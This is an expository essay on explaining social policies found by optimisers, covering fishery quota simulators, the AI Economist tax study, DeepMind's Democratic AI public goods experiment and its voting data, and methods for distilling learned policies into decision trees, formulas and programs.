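# Explaining a social policy found by an optimiser: simple rules, causal mechanisms and how to check them

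## What it means to explain a policy that an optimiser found

A policy is a rule that turns circumstances into a decision. For example, a tax schedule turns an income into a tax bill, and a fishing quota turns a survey of the fish stock into a permitted catch. People have mostly written such rules by hand, but researchers now also use computers to search for them. The search procedure, called an optimiser, tries many candidate rules in a simulator, which is a computer model of the people and institutions concerned. It returns the rule that scores highest on an objective its designers chose. Sometimes that learned rule outperforms every familiar one and nobody can say why. Explaining it is harder than it looks, mostly because "why does it work?" combines several questions.

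### A bay, a planner and a search

In an invented bay with forty fishing boats, a planner announces each spring how many tonnes they may land. The planner could allow the same share of the stock every year. Constant escapement, one of the classical approaches described in *Pretty darn good control* (2023), lets the boats take whatever exceeds a target stock, which can mean several seasons with no catch. The Canadian government recommends a ramp, with no fishing below a lower stock threshold, a fixed share above an upper one, and a share that rises in a straight line between them. Familiar rules like these are the baseline rules that a learned rule has to beat.

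Fisheries scientists already compare such rules by simulation. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues point out in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) that they can only compare rules somebody thought to write down, and that those usually depend on one number, the total weight of the stock. Many small fish can weigh as much as a few large ones, and a manager might well want to treat the two cases differently. The team built a simulator of walleye, a freshwater fish, in the lakes of Alberta. It tracks twenty age classes over a thousand simulated years, with a 2.5% chance each year of an unusually large number of young fish. A simulated survey, with random error, measures the total weight and the mean weight of the fish, and a neural network uses one or both of those numbers to set a fishing rate.

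The search method is usually reinforcement learning. The procedure starts from a more or less arbitrary rule, runs it in the simulator, records the score, and adjusts the rule so that decisions which led to good scores become more likely. It repeats this perhaps millions of times, and needs no theory of how fish populations behave. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the researcher's position "simulator omnipotence", because the owner of a simulator can easily produce millions of histories, while an economist has only the one that happened. But the results depend on the simulator. The algorithms can also settle on an inferior rule without any visible sign that this has happened, and some of a learned rule's odder features may be leftovers of training that add nothing to the score.

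Any explanation of why a learned rule does well is relative to the objective its designers chose. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues used three objectives. The first is the total catch. The second raises each year's catch to the power 0.6 before adding up, which rewards steady catches. Catching 100 tonnes every year scores about 15.8 a year, while catching 200 tonnes every second year scores about 12.0, although the total catch is the same. The third counts only fish older than ten years, for anglers who want trophies. Mean weight was useful to the rule for trophy fishing but, to the team's surprise, not to the other two.

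The walleye simulator contains fish and a fishing rate, and the boats always fish at the rate the policy sets. A model of a society also has to predict how people will respond when the rule changes. One way to do this is to let the simulated people learn too. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained simulated workers to maximise their own after-tax utility while a simulated planner learned to set their taxes. The other way is to use virtual players, which are neural networks trained on records of human participants to predict each person's next move.

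Virtual players are trained on records of people living under one rule, but must predict how people will behave under a new one. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem. Imitation can be quite poor outside the conditions it was trained on, and it misses shifts of a whole group from one settled pattern to another (the paper's example is the sudden jump in telephone adoption once enough people have a phone). The Lucas critique in economics is a closely related worry that past data do not capture how people will respond to a policy they have not yet experienced. Zheng and colleagues argue that their simulated workers escape it, because the workers adapt to each new tax. That seems right, but the workers adapt as rational utility-maximisers, which leaves open whether people would adapt the same way.

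Suppose the bay's simulator includes virtual skippers, and the search returns a rule under which the boats land an average of 90 tonnes a year, compared with 80 under the best baseline rule. The ten-tonne difference is the learned rule's advantage. Unlike any rule that people had proposed, the learned rule closes the bay completely every fourth year, even when the survey shows plenty of fish.

### Two meanings of "mechanism"

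Asking for a policy's mechanism can cause confusion, because in economics a mechanism is an institution. *Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) formally defines it as the actions open to each participant together with an outcome rule, a function from everyone's actions to a result. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, people may submit bids, and the rule determines who gets the painting and at what price. Mechanism design means choosing such rules so that self-interested people produce a result the designer wants.

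Philosophers of science use "mechanism" to mean the parts and activities that bring about an effect, and how they are organised. A vaccine's mechanism, for example, is what happens in the body between the injection and immunity. In the bay, an economist would call the quota system itself, including closures, the mechanism, while a philosopher would use the word for whatever happens among fish and skippers between a closure and a bigger catch.

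A paper on "mechanism design" can thus specify every parameter of a mechanism, in the economist's sense, without explaining how it produces its result. From here on, *rule* means the economist's mechanism, and *causal mechanism* means the chain of steps by which a rule produces its result. Each step is a *causal link*.

### Three questions in one sentence

Suppose the harbour office explains the new policy by saying that the rule closes the bay every fourth year, which lets the fish spawn undisturbed, and so catches rise. This explanation answers three questions, and each answer could be right while the next is wrong.

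The staff can find out what the rule does by feeding situations into it and looking at its decisions. They don't need to know anything about fish to do this, but they can still get it wrong. For example, they might conclude that the rule closes the bay every fourth year, when it actually closes the bay whenever mean weight falls below some figure, which happened every fourth year in the runs they looked at. In a bay where fish grow more slowly, the two descriptions would predict different closures. If the staff check a wide range of conditions and the four-year cycle holds, their description is correct.

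*Why does it win inside the simulator?* The rule wins because of how the virtual skippers decide how much to land. They take last year's landings and add a little, so under every baseline rule their illegal catch above the quota creeps upward. A closure leaves them with no landings to copy, so they start again at the legal quota. When the staff switch the copying off, the rule's advantage disappears. The office had described the rule correctly but was wrong to attribute its success to spawning. When the staff alter the simulator so that a closed year produces no more young fish than an open one, the advantage falls only from ten tonnes to nine.

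*Do the same causes operate among real people?* Even if the office corrects its story and the copying account is exactly right about the simulator, it may still be false of the bay. The virtual skippers copy last year's landings because the modellers gave them no other history. Real skippers keep logbooks and remember the season before the closure. They may also fish harder before a closure they can see coming, and they can take their boats round the headland during it. In that case the closure costs them a season's income without resetting anything.

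A policy can also succeed for a reason the office has ruled out. Closures might raise catches in the real bay because of spawning, whose effect the simulator understated. If the office believes the copying explanation, under which any break in fishing will do, it might later move the closed months outside the spawning season and lose the benefit without understanding why.

These explanations also need different evidence. We can establish what the rule does from the rule itself, and why it wins in the simulator from the simulator. Showing that real skippers behave like the simulated ones requires observing real skippers. One method for this is process tracing, which political scientists use to test a causal chain within a single case by looking for the evidence each link should leave.

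The tax experiment of Zheng and colleagues shows the same separation in real research. In one of their simulated worlds, with four workers, the learned tax schedule beat the Saez formula, a well-known result of optimal tax theory, by 8% on a measure of welfare and by 12% on the product of equality and productivity. The schedule is a list of tax rates, so it is easy to see what it does. Zheng and colleagues argue that it wins because the Saez formula leaves out interactions between workers, such as trade, which their simulator includes. They make no claim about real economies and explicitly warn against applying the results to them. Reading their argument about the Saez formula as a finding about actual taxpayers would repeat the harbour office's mistake. Rawat regards the result as suggestive rather than decisive, partly because the ranking could change if people responded to taxes in ways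 the simulated workers could not.

### Opportunity or error

Why not just trust the score? A rule that lands ten more tonnes a year has surely earned something.

A search for high scores also selects for errors that raise scores. If a thousand candidate rules would all do equally well in the real bay, but a simulator misjudges each of them at random with a standard deviation of 5 tonnes a year, the highest-scoring rule will appear about 16 tonnes a year better than the average candidate, even though it is no better. In actual searches, similar rules share similar errors, so this calculation doesn't apply exactly, but the bias is in the same direction. The baseline rules' scores are inflated far less, because there are only a handful of these rules and nobody picked them for their scores in this simulator.

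Errors that an optimiser can use can be hard to spot in advance. Rawat's survey includes a small simulated fishery in which the stock can yield at most 1 unit a year indefinitely. A short-sighted agent takes 1.5 and empties the fishery within about fifteen years. It then keeps earning about a sixth of the best possible profit for ever, because the growth equation adds a random term, representing good and bad years, even when the stock is zero. This creates new fish, which the agent catches. The random term is small enough that emptying the fishery still scores badly, so the flaw does not harm the comparison. With a larger term, emptying the fishery would score much less badly, and a sufficiently thorough optimiser would have a reason to consider it.

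A surprising rule can still be right. People may have overlooked the four-year closure because no analyst would think to close a healthy fishery, and if real skippers do copy last year's landings, the rule is a discovery. Its score is the same whether or not they do. Tacchetti and colleagues mention that the original AI Economist study produced marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. Those rates could reflect an insight that politics has kept people from reaching, or they could arise because simulated workers lack some of the responses of real ones. Tacchetti and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and present the rates as a case of simulated agents failing to capture human behaviour. Rawat leaves open the general question of when a learned model is accurate enough to support a conclusion about economic policy.

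A familiar rule usually has a record from many places and years, even if that record is messy. The only evidence for the learned rule comes from the simulator that produced it, so justifying the rule requires finding out which features of the simulator it relies on and whether the real world shares them.

### The public goods game

Much of the evidence on learned social rules comes from laboratory games, in which researchers can test a rule on real people by paying them a small amount. In the most important of these, the public goods game, each player receives some coins and privately decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and pays it out to the players.

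In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used groups of four and multiplied contributions to a shared pot by 1.6. When the pot is shared equally, each coin contributed returns 0.4 coins to each player, so the group gains 0.6 and the contributor loses 0.6. If four players with ten coins each contribute everything, each ends the round with 16. If one keeps all ten while the others contribute everything, each player receives 12 from the pot and the one who kept their coins ends with 22. Benefiting from others' contributions without contributing is called free riding. If everyone does it, each player ends with ten. Contributions under equal sharing fell over the rounds in this experiment, as they had in earlier ones. Fishing poses the same problem in reverse, because people are tempted to take too much from a common stock.

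The players may start with unequal amounts. Economists measure this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. For *n* people with amounts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and mean *m*, it is the sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all ordered pairs, divided by 2*n*²*m*. If one player receives ten coins and the other three receive two each, the mean is 4 and the differences add up to 48, so the coefficient is 48 / (2 × 16 × 4) = 0.375. Koster and colleagues report it as 0.38 and compare it with present-day Russia. The coefficient does not depend on the total amount, so it is 0 whether four players have one coin each or sixteen each.

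With these unequal endowments, how to share the pot becomes a political question. If everyone contributes everything, equal sharing gives each player 6.4 coins and brings the Gini coefficient down to 0, but the richest player started with ten and has a strong incentive to stop contributing. Paying each player 1.6 times their own contribution removes the temptation to free ride, but leaves the group with 16, 3.2, 3.2 and 3.2 coins, as unequal as before. There are endless rules between these two, and a DeepMind team used an optimiser to search them for one that players would vote for.

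## DeepMind's Democratic AI rule and the explanation its authors gave

Koster and colleagues at DeepMind called their method Democratic AI because its optimiser searched for the rule that would win the most votes. They had people play the public goods game online for money in groups of four. One randomly chosen player in each group, the "head", received ten coins every round. The other three, the "tails", each received two, four, six, eight or ten coins per round. The amount was the same for all three tails and stayed fixed for the whole session.

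Each group began with ten practice rounds in which everyone got an equal share of the pot. It then played ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, in an order that varied between groups. Players knew the rules only as "referee A" and "referee B", so they had to work out from their payouts what each referee rewarded. Then they voted on which referee should run four more paid rounds. The chance of getting A equalled A's share of the four votes, so a player could never gain by voting for the referee they liked less.

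### Three familiar rules and the ones between them

The team chose three baseline rules. The strict egalitarian rule gives every player an equal share. The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule bases each player's share on the fraction of their endowment that they contributed, so that people are held responsible for their choices but not for their starting position.

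Suppose the head has ten coins and contributes five, while the tails have four each. Ann contributes all four, Ben two and Cat none. The eleven coins in the pot grow to 17.6.

| Player | Endowment | Contribution | Strict egalitarian payout | Libertarian payout | Liberal egalitarian payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Ann | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
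| Cat | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the pot divided in proportion to the fractions. These add up to 2 (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0), so a player who contributed everything gets half the pot, or 8.8 coins, and one who contributed half gets 4.4. The head player contributed the most coins but gets back fewer than they put in.

A formula with two adjustable numbers, *v* and *w*, covers all three rules and a continuous range between them. Player *i* receives

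*yᵢ* = *v* · relᵢ + (1 − *v*) · absᵢ

absᵢ = *r* · [*w* · *cᵢ* + (1 − *w*) · *c*₋ᵢ]

relᵢ = *r* · (*C*/*P*) · [*w* · *ρᵢ* + (1 − *w*) · *ρ*₋ᵢ]

Here *r* is the growth factor of 1.6, *cᵢ* is the player's contribution in coins and *ρᵢ* is the same contribution as a fraction of their endowment. *c*₋ᵢ and *ρ*₋ᵢ are the averages over the other three players, and *C* and *P* are the totals over all four. The number *w* sets how far a payout depends on the player's own contribution, and *v* sets whether contributions count as fractions or as coins. With *w* = 1, the formula gives the libertarian rule at *v* = 0 and the liberal egalitarian rule at *v* = 1. At *v* = ½, Ann would get 7.6 coins and the head 6.2. With *w* = ¼, everyone gets an equal share whatever *v* is.

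When all four players have the same endowment, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, because a given number of coins is then the same fraction of each player's endowment. Both rules pay nothing to a player who, like Cat, contributes nothing.

The liberal egalitarian rule can leave the head worse off even when everyone contributes everything. It then pays the same as equal sharing, so a head among two-coin tails again ends up with less than the ten coins they could have kept. The head breaks even when the tails have five coins each, and ends up with 13.6 when they have eight. In a first experiment with 756 people, Koster and colleagues found the behaviour this arithmetic suggests. Tails quickly learned to contribute under the liberal egalitarian rule, but heads did not raise their contributions and contributed less when the tails were poorer.

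### Training a population of voters

The optimiser needed far more games than people could play, so the team built virtual players from pilot sessions with about 4,000 people. Each virtual player predicts a person's next contribution from everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts. It has a memory, so its prediction can depend on the whole game so far.

Virtual players also had to vote. In the pilots, what best predicted a person's vote was payout relative to endowment, and the team wrote this into a formula:

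probability of voting for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4*d*))

*d* is the player's total payout over ten rounds under A minus their total under B, divided by their endowment. If A pays a player four coins more than B over the whole game, *d* is 1 for a tail with four coins, and the probability of a vote for A is 80%. For the head, *d* is only 0.4 and the probability is 64%. Moving four coins from the head to a tail therefore raises the tail's probability of voting for A by 30 percentage points and lowers the head's by 14, as long as nobody changes their contributions in response. A virtual player's vote depends only on *d*, not on what the other players contributed or received.

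The team then held a tournament in the simulator between rules from the two-number family. The liberal egalitarian rule beat all the others, though it took only 53.3% of the votes against the libertarian one, and the team used it as the opponent in training. In each of 10,000 updates, the optimiser simulated 512 pairs of games, with one game in each pair under the rule being trained and the other under the liberal egalitarian rule, and adjusted the network to win more of the 2,048 votes. The team tested the results on new people, used their data to improve the virtual players, and repeated the cycle. It named the final learned rule the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM.

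### Drawing a rule that has no memory

The network that divides the pot receives twelve numbers, which are the four endowments, the four contributions and the four contributions as fractions of endowment. It returns four shares that add up to one. It has no information about earlier rounds, and it treats players the same way whatever order they are listed in.

Koster and colleagues deliberately left out memory, mostly so that people could understand the result. A rule with memory might pay a player less in one round because of something they did six rounds earlier, and describing it would mean describing its response to every possible history. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, a follow-up in the same game, wrote that they could not have analysed their learned rule if the network had had memory. Leaving out memory also keeps the rule from tracking individuals. Koster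 and colleagues did not report training a version with memory for comparison, so it is unknown how many votes, if any, this lost. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) did give the network a memory in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, which reports a later experiment on a shared resource that players could exhaust.

Because the rule has no memory, the team could draw it as a coloured surface for each endowment condition, which they called a "beach plot". The horizontal axis is the fraction that the tails contribute, the vertical axis is the fraction that the head contributes, and the colour is the share of the pot that goes to the head. Koster and colleagues say that two dimensions can capture the rule, which is true only after some averaging. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, the study's preprint (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022),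 explains that the three tails' contributions are averaged into one value.

That average loses a lot of information. When the tails have four coins each, there are 385 different combinations of contributions, even if we treat the tails as interchangeable, but the plot has only 143 points. If Ann, Ben and Cat each contribute two of their four coins, they land on the same point as if Ann contributes four, Ben two and Cat none, even though Cat is free riding on Ann in the second case. The plot is a good guide to how the rule divides money between the head and the tails as a group, but it doesn't show how the rule treats a single tail who free rides, although three quarters of the players are tails.

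### How people voted

Koster and colleagues report that the learned rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. The last figure comes from 951 votes out of 1,744, but the counts in the preprint's table add up to 951 out of 1,768, or 53.8%. The larger total is probably right, because the paper's figure of 4,776 participants in its first three experiments requires 1,768 people in this comparison. DeepMind has released the data and a notebook that readers can use to recount the votes.

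The table gives the preprint's figures for the learned rule's share of human votes, by endowment. Figures in brackets are the virtual players' forecasts, where there are any. The last column is for a rival rule that the team trained on a different kind of simulated player.

| Tails' endowment | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against the rule trained on rational players |
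|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% (60.5%) | 62.2% (60.6%) | 43.5% (51.3%) | 55.4% |
| 4 | 70.3% (61.7%) | 66.7% (54.6%) | 51.8% (51.0%) | 51.4% |
| 6 | 62.8% (64.4%) | 58.3% (53.0%) | 58.2% (51.6%) | 66.7% |
| 8 | 68.8% (64.2%) | 57.5% (52.3%) | 51.1% (51.5%) | 64.5% |
| 10 | 70.7% (67.5%) | 59.8% (52.1%) | 64.5% (51.9%) | 48.0% |

The learned rule may have lost to the liberal egalitarian rule where inequality was greatest. Koster and colleagues pooled the groups whose tail players had two coins with those whose tail players had four, found that the learned rule won 47.4% of the vote, and reported no reliable difference. Their published test was one-tailed, so it could detect a win for the learned rule but not a loss. In the two-coin groups alone, the learned rule's share was 43.5%. That is about 2.5 standard errors below half if the four members of each group voted independently, and about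 1.2 if each group voted as a bloc. The true figure is somewhere in between, because the members of each group had played the same games.

The team used the rule in the last column to test whether the human data mattered. They replaced the virtual players with "rational players", which are given the exact rule and keep adjusting their contributions in whatever direction raises their own return. Training against these players produced a rule that, under unequal endowments, paid mostly the tails and neglected the head. When people played under it, the heads soon stopped contributing, groups earned less overall, and 57.2% of 736 people preferred the original learned rule. The original rule's lead was smaller in the two most unequal conditions than in the two milder ones, which is surprising because neglecting the head should do the most damage where the head holds most of the money. With equal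 endowments, the two learned rules were about equally popular.

For the last comparison, the team recruited 61 people who had played before, trained them for up to an hour, and paid them £2 for each vote they won as referees. They refereed games in which the tails had four coins each. The referees could use their memory of earlier rounds, which the learned rule lacked, but 62.4% of the 244 players preferred the learned rule (63.3% in the preprint's main text). The team delayed the learned rule's decisions, making it slightly slower than the people, so speed can't explain the result. The human referees' payouts followed contributions less closely. They were less willing to pay the head very little, and they rewarded tails too little when they contributed most of their coins.

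### Generosity, sanctions and the pot that always empties

The Democratic AI rule mostly pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, as the liberal egalitarian rule does, and this helps those who started with less. Unlike that rule, it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their endowment. Koster and colleagues argue that this combination balances the group's total earnings and equality well. They also conclude that the optimiser had in effect discovered that "humans facing social dilemmas prefer mechanisms that allow for sanction of free riders".

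A complete free rider already gets nothing under the liberal egalitarian rule, and no rule can pay less than zero. The learned rule differs in how it treats someone who contributes a little. A tail player who contributes one coin of four would receive a modest payout under the liberal egalitarian rule and next to nothing under the learned one. So if people preferred the learned rule to the liberal egalitarian one because they like sanctions, they must like sanctioning people who contribute only a little.

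The threshold also can't hold in every round. The four shares must add up to one, so if all four players contribute a fifth of their coins, the whole pot still goes back to them. So whether a small contribution earns anything must depend on what the others contributed.

For the same reason, any coin that the rule withholds from one player goes to another. In DeepMind's public announcement of the study, Koster and colleagues described the same feature as a special reward for players whose relative contribution was generous, which might encourage others to do the same. Both descriptions fit the payments but suggest different causes. People might vote for the rule because they like to see free riders receive less, or because it paid them well when they were generous.

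Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the original authors, later offered another explanation for groups with equal endowments. In those groups, the learned rule paid generous players more than proportionally to their contributions, "presumably" so that people would learn sooner that contributing pays. On this account, people vote for the rule because they make more money in the early rounds, even if they have no opinion about free riders.

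Some evidence suggests that the threshold is not an accident of training. Balaguer and colleagues started again from a random rule, trained it only against copies of itself, and replaced the formula based on relative payout with a vote model fitted to data. They arrived at a similar rule, which also gave very little in return for small contributions, and it won 54.3% of human votes against the liberal egalitarian rule (p < 0.06). Two searches with different vote models have therefore produced a similar threshold, though both relied on networks that imitate people playing the same game.

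### Voters with no opinion about free riders

The simulator poses a problem for the conclusion about human preferences, because a virtual player's vote depends only on its own payouts. Punishing a free rider affects that vote only if it changes what the player receives. If the threshold won votes in the simulator, it did so by changing payouts, either by moving coins from players who contributed little to players who contributed a lot or by getting players to contribute more. Because the virtual players imitate real ones, the optimiser may well have learned how people's contributions change when small contributions earn nothing, but it could not have learned whether people like a rule that works this way.

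People may still like the rule, and the preprint has two kinds of evidence on what influenced their votes. One is a regression that predicts each person's vote from three differences between the learned rule and its rival: the person's payout relative to endowment, their payout in coins and the group's total contributions. Only relative payout predicted votes in the comparisons with all four rivals, which supports the formula that the virtual players used. But payout in coins, which that formula ignores, also mattered. Its *t*-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from noise, was 5.31 against the liberal egalitarian rule, compared with 4.15 for relative payout. Against the libertarian rule, the figures were 3.72 and 2.45. Group contributions had no clear effect once the regression included payouts.

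The regression's intercept estimates how people would vote if the two rules had paid them the same and drawn the same contributions. Against the strict egalitarian rule it was close to zero, so payouts can account for that victory. Against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules it was clearly in the learned rule's favour, with *t*-statistics of 5.57 and 3.21. Koster and colleagues conclude that variables outside the model were also influencing votes. These could include a preference for sanctions, a sense that the rule was fair, or a tendency to remember the last few rounds better than the first, which the regression would miss because it only uses totals over all ten.

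The team also asked players seven questions after the vote, such as which referee would be fairer and which would be better for them personally. The answer about personal benefit was by far the best predictor of votes, and the preprint describes voting as mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested. The only answer that did not predict votes was about which referee was "more permissive or lenient". If people voted for the learned rule because it was strict, we would expect those who noticed the strictness to be more likely to vote for it.

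I would not rely much on these answers in either direction, though, because people gave them just after voting and may have been justifying their choice. They rated the learned rule as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian rule, which pays everyone the same amount every time. Those ratings seem to reflect general approval more than a judgment of transparency.

### Where the forecasts missed

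The optimiser trained the learned rule against the liberal egalitarian rule for 10,000 updates. When the virtual players chose between the two, they gave the learned rule a narrow majority in every endowment condition, between 51.0% and 51.9% of their votes. Real people gave it between 43.5% and 64.5%.

The simulator forecast the large win over the strict egalitarian rule quite well, and the preprint's plots of how many coins people contributed look much the same for virtual and real players. It did worst with equal endowments, where the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, so the two comparisons amount to one larger experiment. The learned rule won 319 of the 504 votes in that combined experiment, or 63%, against a forecast of 52%. Even if all the members of each group had voted the same way, the gap would be about 2.5 standard errors. That somewhat overstates the evidence,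 because this condition stands out partly for having the largest gap, but chance alone is still not a convincing explanation.

When endowments are equal, rewarding contributions relative to means is the same as rewarding contributions, which the liberal egalitarian rule also does. That half of the authors' explanation therefore can't account for the learned rule's advantage among human voters, and only its departure from proportional payment can. In contests between the two rules, that advantage was largest when endowments were equal. The simulator, whose voters care only about their own relative payout, failed to predict most of it. This is consistent with the regression's intercept, and people may also have had a real preference for strictness, which the optimiser had never been selecting for.

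The rule trained on rational players complicates this account. With equal endowments, it did as well as the original learned rule, even though the players it trained on had no human habits or feelings about free riders. These players change their contributions faster when an extra coin earns more, so training on them would favour steep rewards. This is roughly the faster-learning explanation that Tacchetti and colleagues give. People could still have liked the resulting rule for a different reason.

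At the other extreme, when the tail players had two coins each, people liked the learned rule less than the simulator predicted. If people generally liked sanctions, the rule should have received more votes there too. A threshold near one half may have little effect when a player can contribute only nothing, half or everything, but this would explain a tie better than a loss.

The team could have separated these possibilities by testing the learned rule against a copy that paid small contributions as the liberal egalitarian rule does and was otherwise as close to the original as a fixed pot allows. None of the published comparisons removed the sanction alone. The human referees differed from the learned rule in how they rewarded generous tail players as well as in how they treated the head player, and the rule trained on rational players differed in its whole approach to inequality. The contest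 with the liberal egalitarian rule comes closest, since that rule also rewards contributions relative to means and has no threshold. If the sanction accounts for the entire difference, it raised the learned rule's share of the vote by about four percentage points on average, and may have lowered it in the most unequal groups.

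## Turning a learned policy into simple rules and measuring what is lost

Koster and colleagues' beach plots show roughly how the Democratic AI rule divides a pot, but nobody could use them to work out the payouts in a game. Distillation means building a short, readable rule that makes much the same decisions as a learned one and could take its place. People can read this surrogate rule instead of a neural network and run it as a policy to see how well it does. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 34 works that build surrogates for learned policies, half of which use decision trees.

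### Copying decisions into a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision. In a fishery, the first question might be whether the stock is below 300 tonnes. If it is, the bay closes, and if not, the next question might be whether the average fish weighs less than a kilogram.

To build such a tree, analysts run the learned rule in its simulator and record each situation and the rule's decision. A fitting algorithm tries many questions, keeps the one that best separates the records by decision, and repeats this within each of the two groups. It stops when every group contains only one decision or when the tree reaches a size limit.

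These records only cover situations that the learned rule gets into. If the learned rule never lets the stock fall below 300 tonnes, the records don't show what it would do at 200. A tree that allows slightly too much to be taken may still bring the stock down to 200, and its decisions there would not be based on any recorded examples.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell introduced a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). As the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it, the copy acts in the simulator, and the expert labels every situation the copy reaches with the decision the copy should have made. The analysts add these labels to the existing records, fit a new copy to all the data, and repeat. This suits distillation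 well because the expert is a neural network that can label millions of situations with little compute. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 surrogates for standard control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. Where they compared the two methods, plain copying did worse than DAgger.

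DAgger still treats all mistakes alike. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, which concentrates on situations where a mistake would greatly reduce the total score. For each recorded situation, it estimates the total score that would follow from the learned rule's choice and from the worst available choice. It then samples records in proportion to the difference, so the data used to fit the tree rarely include a day on which every decision works equally well. The resulting trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. With fewer than 1,000 nodes (a node is one question or one final decision), they played a version of the video game Pong perfectly.

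VIPER's weights depend on the worst possible mistake, which may not be the one the tree makes. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) instead gives every possible decision its own penalty. Where a small tree can't match the learned rule, it can then choose an alternative with a low penalty.

### Formulas chosen by hand

Analysts can also choose the form of the surrogate themselves and let a computer fill in the details, as Koster, Pîslar and colleagues did with a simple interpolating rule in their shared-resource game. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, did it for an offshore wind farm in Belgium. The farm schedules its output in advance and pays or earns money when it deviates, depending on whether the grid has too much power or too little.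 A neural network had learned how far to deviate from minute to minute. The team replaced it with a sum:

deviation = constant + Σ *fᵢ*(*zᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*)

The inputs *z* include the latest price estimate and a forecast of the grid's surplus. A reader can plot each *fᵢ* as a curve and each *fᵢⱼ* as a heat map showing how two inputs interact. People choose which terms to include, and the algorithm fits their shapes.

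The team first fitted a formula with all the single-input terms and the strongest pairs, then removed or changed terms that an expert couldn't justify. One term raised output whenever the farm had already delivered more than it had scheduled. This makes sense if the farm was continuing a deliberate strategy, but the excess could also come from a bad wind forecast, so the team replaced the term with one that accounts for the forecast error. In a final version, they gave more weight to records in which the learned rule earned more than a price-threshold rule of a kind common in the industry.

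### Rules written as programs

A program can express some rules, such as taking turns, more naturally than a tree or a sum. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) defined a small programming language and searched it for the program whose decisions were closest to those of a neural network. In a simulated car race, the programs sometimes steered more smoothly than the networks and transferred better to new tracks.

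More recent work uses language models to propose the programs. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes this as replacing the hand-designed search methods of earlier work. In *MEMENTO*, for example, Sygkounas (2026) had a language model write variants of a robot-control program and kept the one that performed best in simulation. The best program for one set of tasks also ran on a physical robot arm.

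The score guided Sygkounas's search directly, so the simple rule was the policy from the start, not a copy of a neural network. Saulières counted 54 works that train an understandable policy directly, compared with the 34 that build surrogates.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) applied direct search to a social dilemma called Cleanup, in which ten players collect apples that grow back only if the river is clean enough. A player loses a point by cleaning, but everyone benefits. One language model wrote the players' program in Python and revised it based on the scores, while a second rewrote the first one's instructions and tools. The second model always added an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a rota for cleaning, when the objective was the return of the worst-off player, but never when it was the players' total return.

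When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, the worst-off player's return rose to 290, from between −99 and −84. Total output was only 1% below that of the programs optimised for output. A rota is easy to understand, but a single program controlled all ten players, so none of them could skip a turn. Gallego therefore describes the rota as a solution to a scheduling problem, and whether self-interested players would keep to it remains an open question.

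Direct training avoids any gap between the policy and its readable form, but searching among trees or programs is often harder than training a network, because an optimiser can adjust a network's numbers in small steps. Bastani and colleagues found that an earlier method for training trees directly failed even at balancing a pole on a cart. More recently, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, reduced the number of candidates the search had to try. They trained a model on 50,000 example programs, and it then tried at most 63 candidates on each of six small tasks. An older method had tried between 295 and 30,278, with similar results on most of the tasks.

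Training a simple rule directly also doesn't explain a policy that an optimiser has already found. Without training a less restricted rule for comparison, we can't tell how much performance is lost by keeping the rule simple.

### Three fidelity gaps

When there is a learned rule to compare with, analysts can measure the difference in three ways. The most common measure is the share of matching decisions. For *n* situations *s*₁ to *sₙ*,

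match = (number of situations where surrogate(*sᵢ*) = learned(*sᵢ*)) / *n*

The match rate depends on which policy was run to produce the test situations. A surrogate may match the learned policy well in situations the learned policy reaches, but badly in situations the surrogate reaches. The match rate can also be high for trivial reasons. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), one network playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man always made the same move, so every surrogate matched it perfectly. For decisions that are amounts, such as taxes or payouts, exact matches are rare, so the average size of the difference is more useful.

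The outcome gap is *J*(learned) − *J*(surrogate), where *J* is a rule's average score on the objective. Ten tonnes of fish may be a large loss or a trivial one, so it helps to compare the gap with what the learned rule gained in the first place:

share of advantage kept = (*J*(surrogate) − *J*(baseline)) / (*J*(learned) − *J*(baseline))

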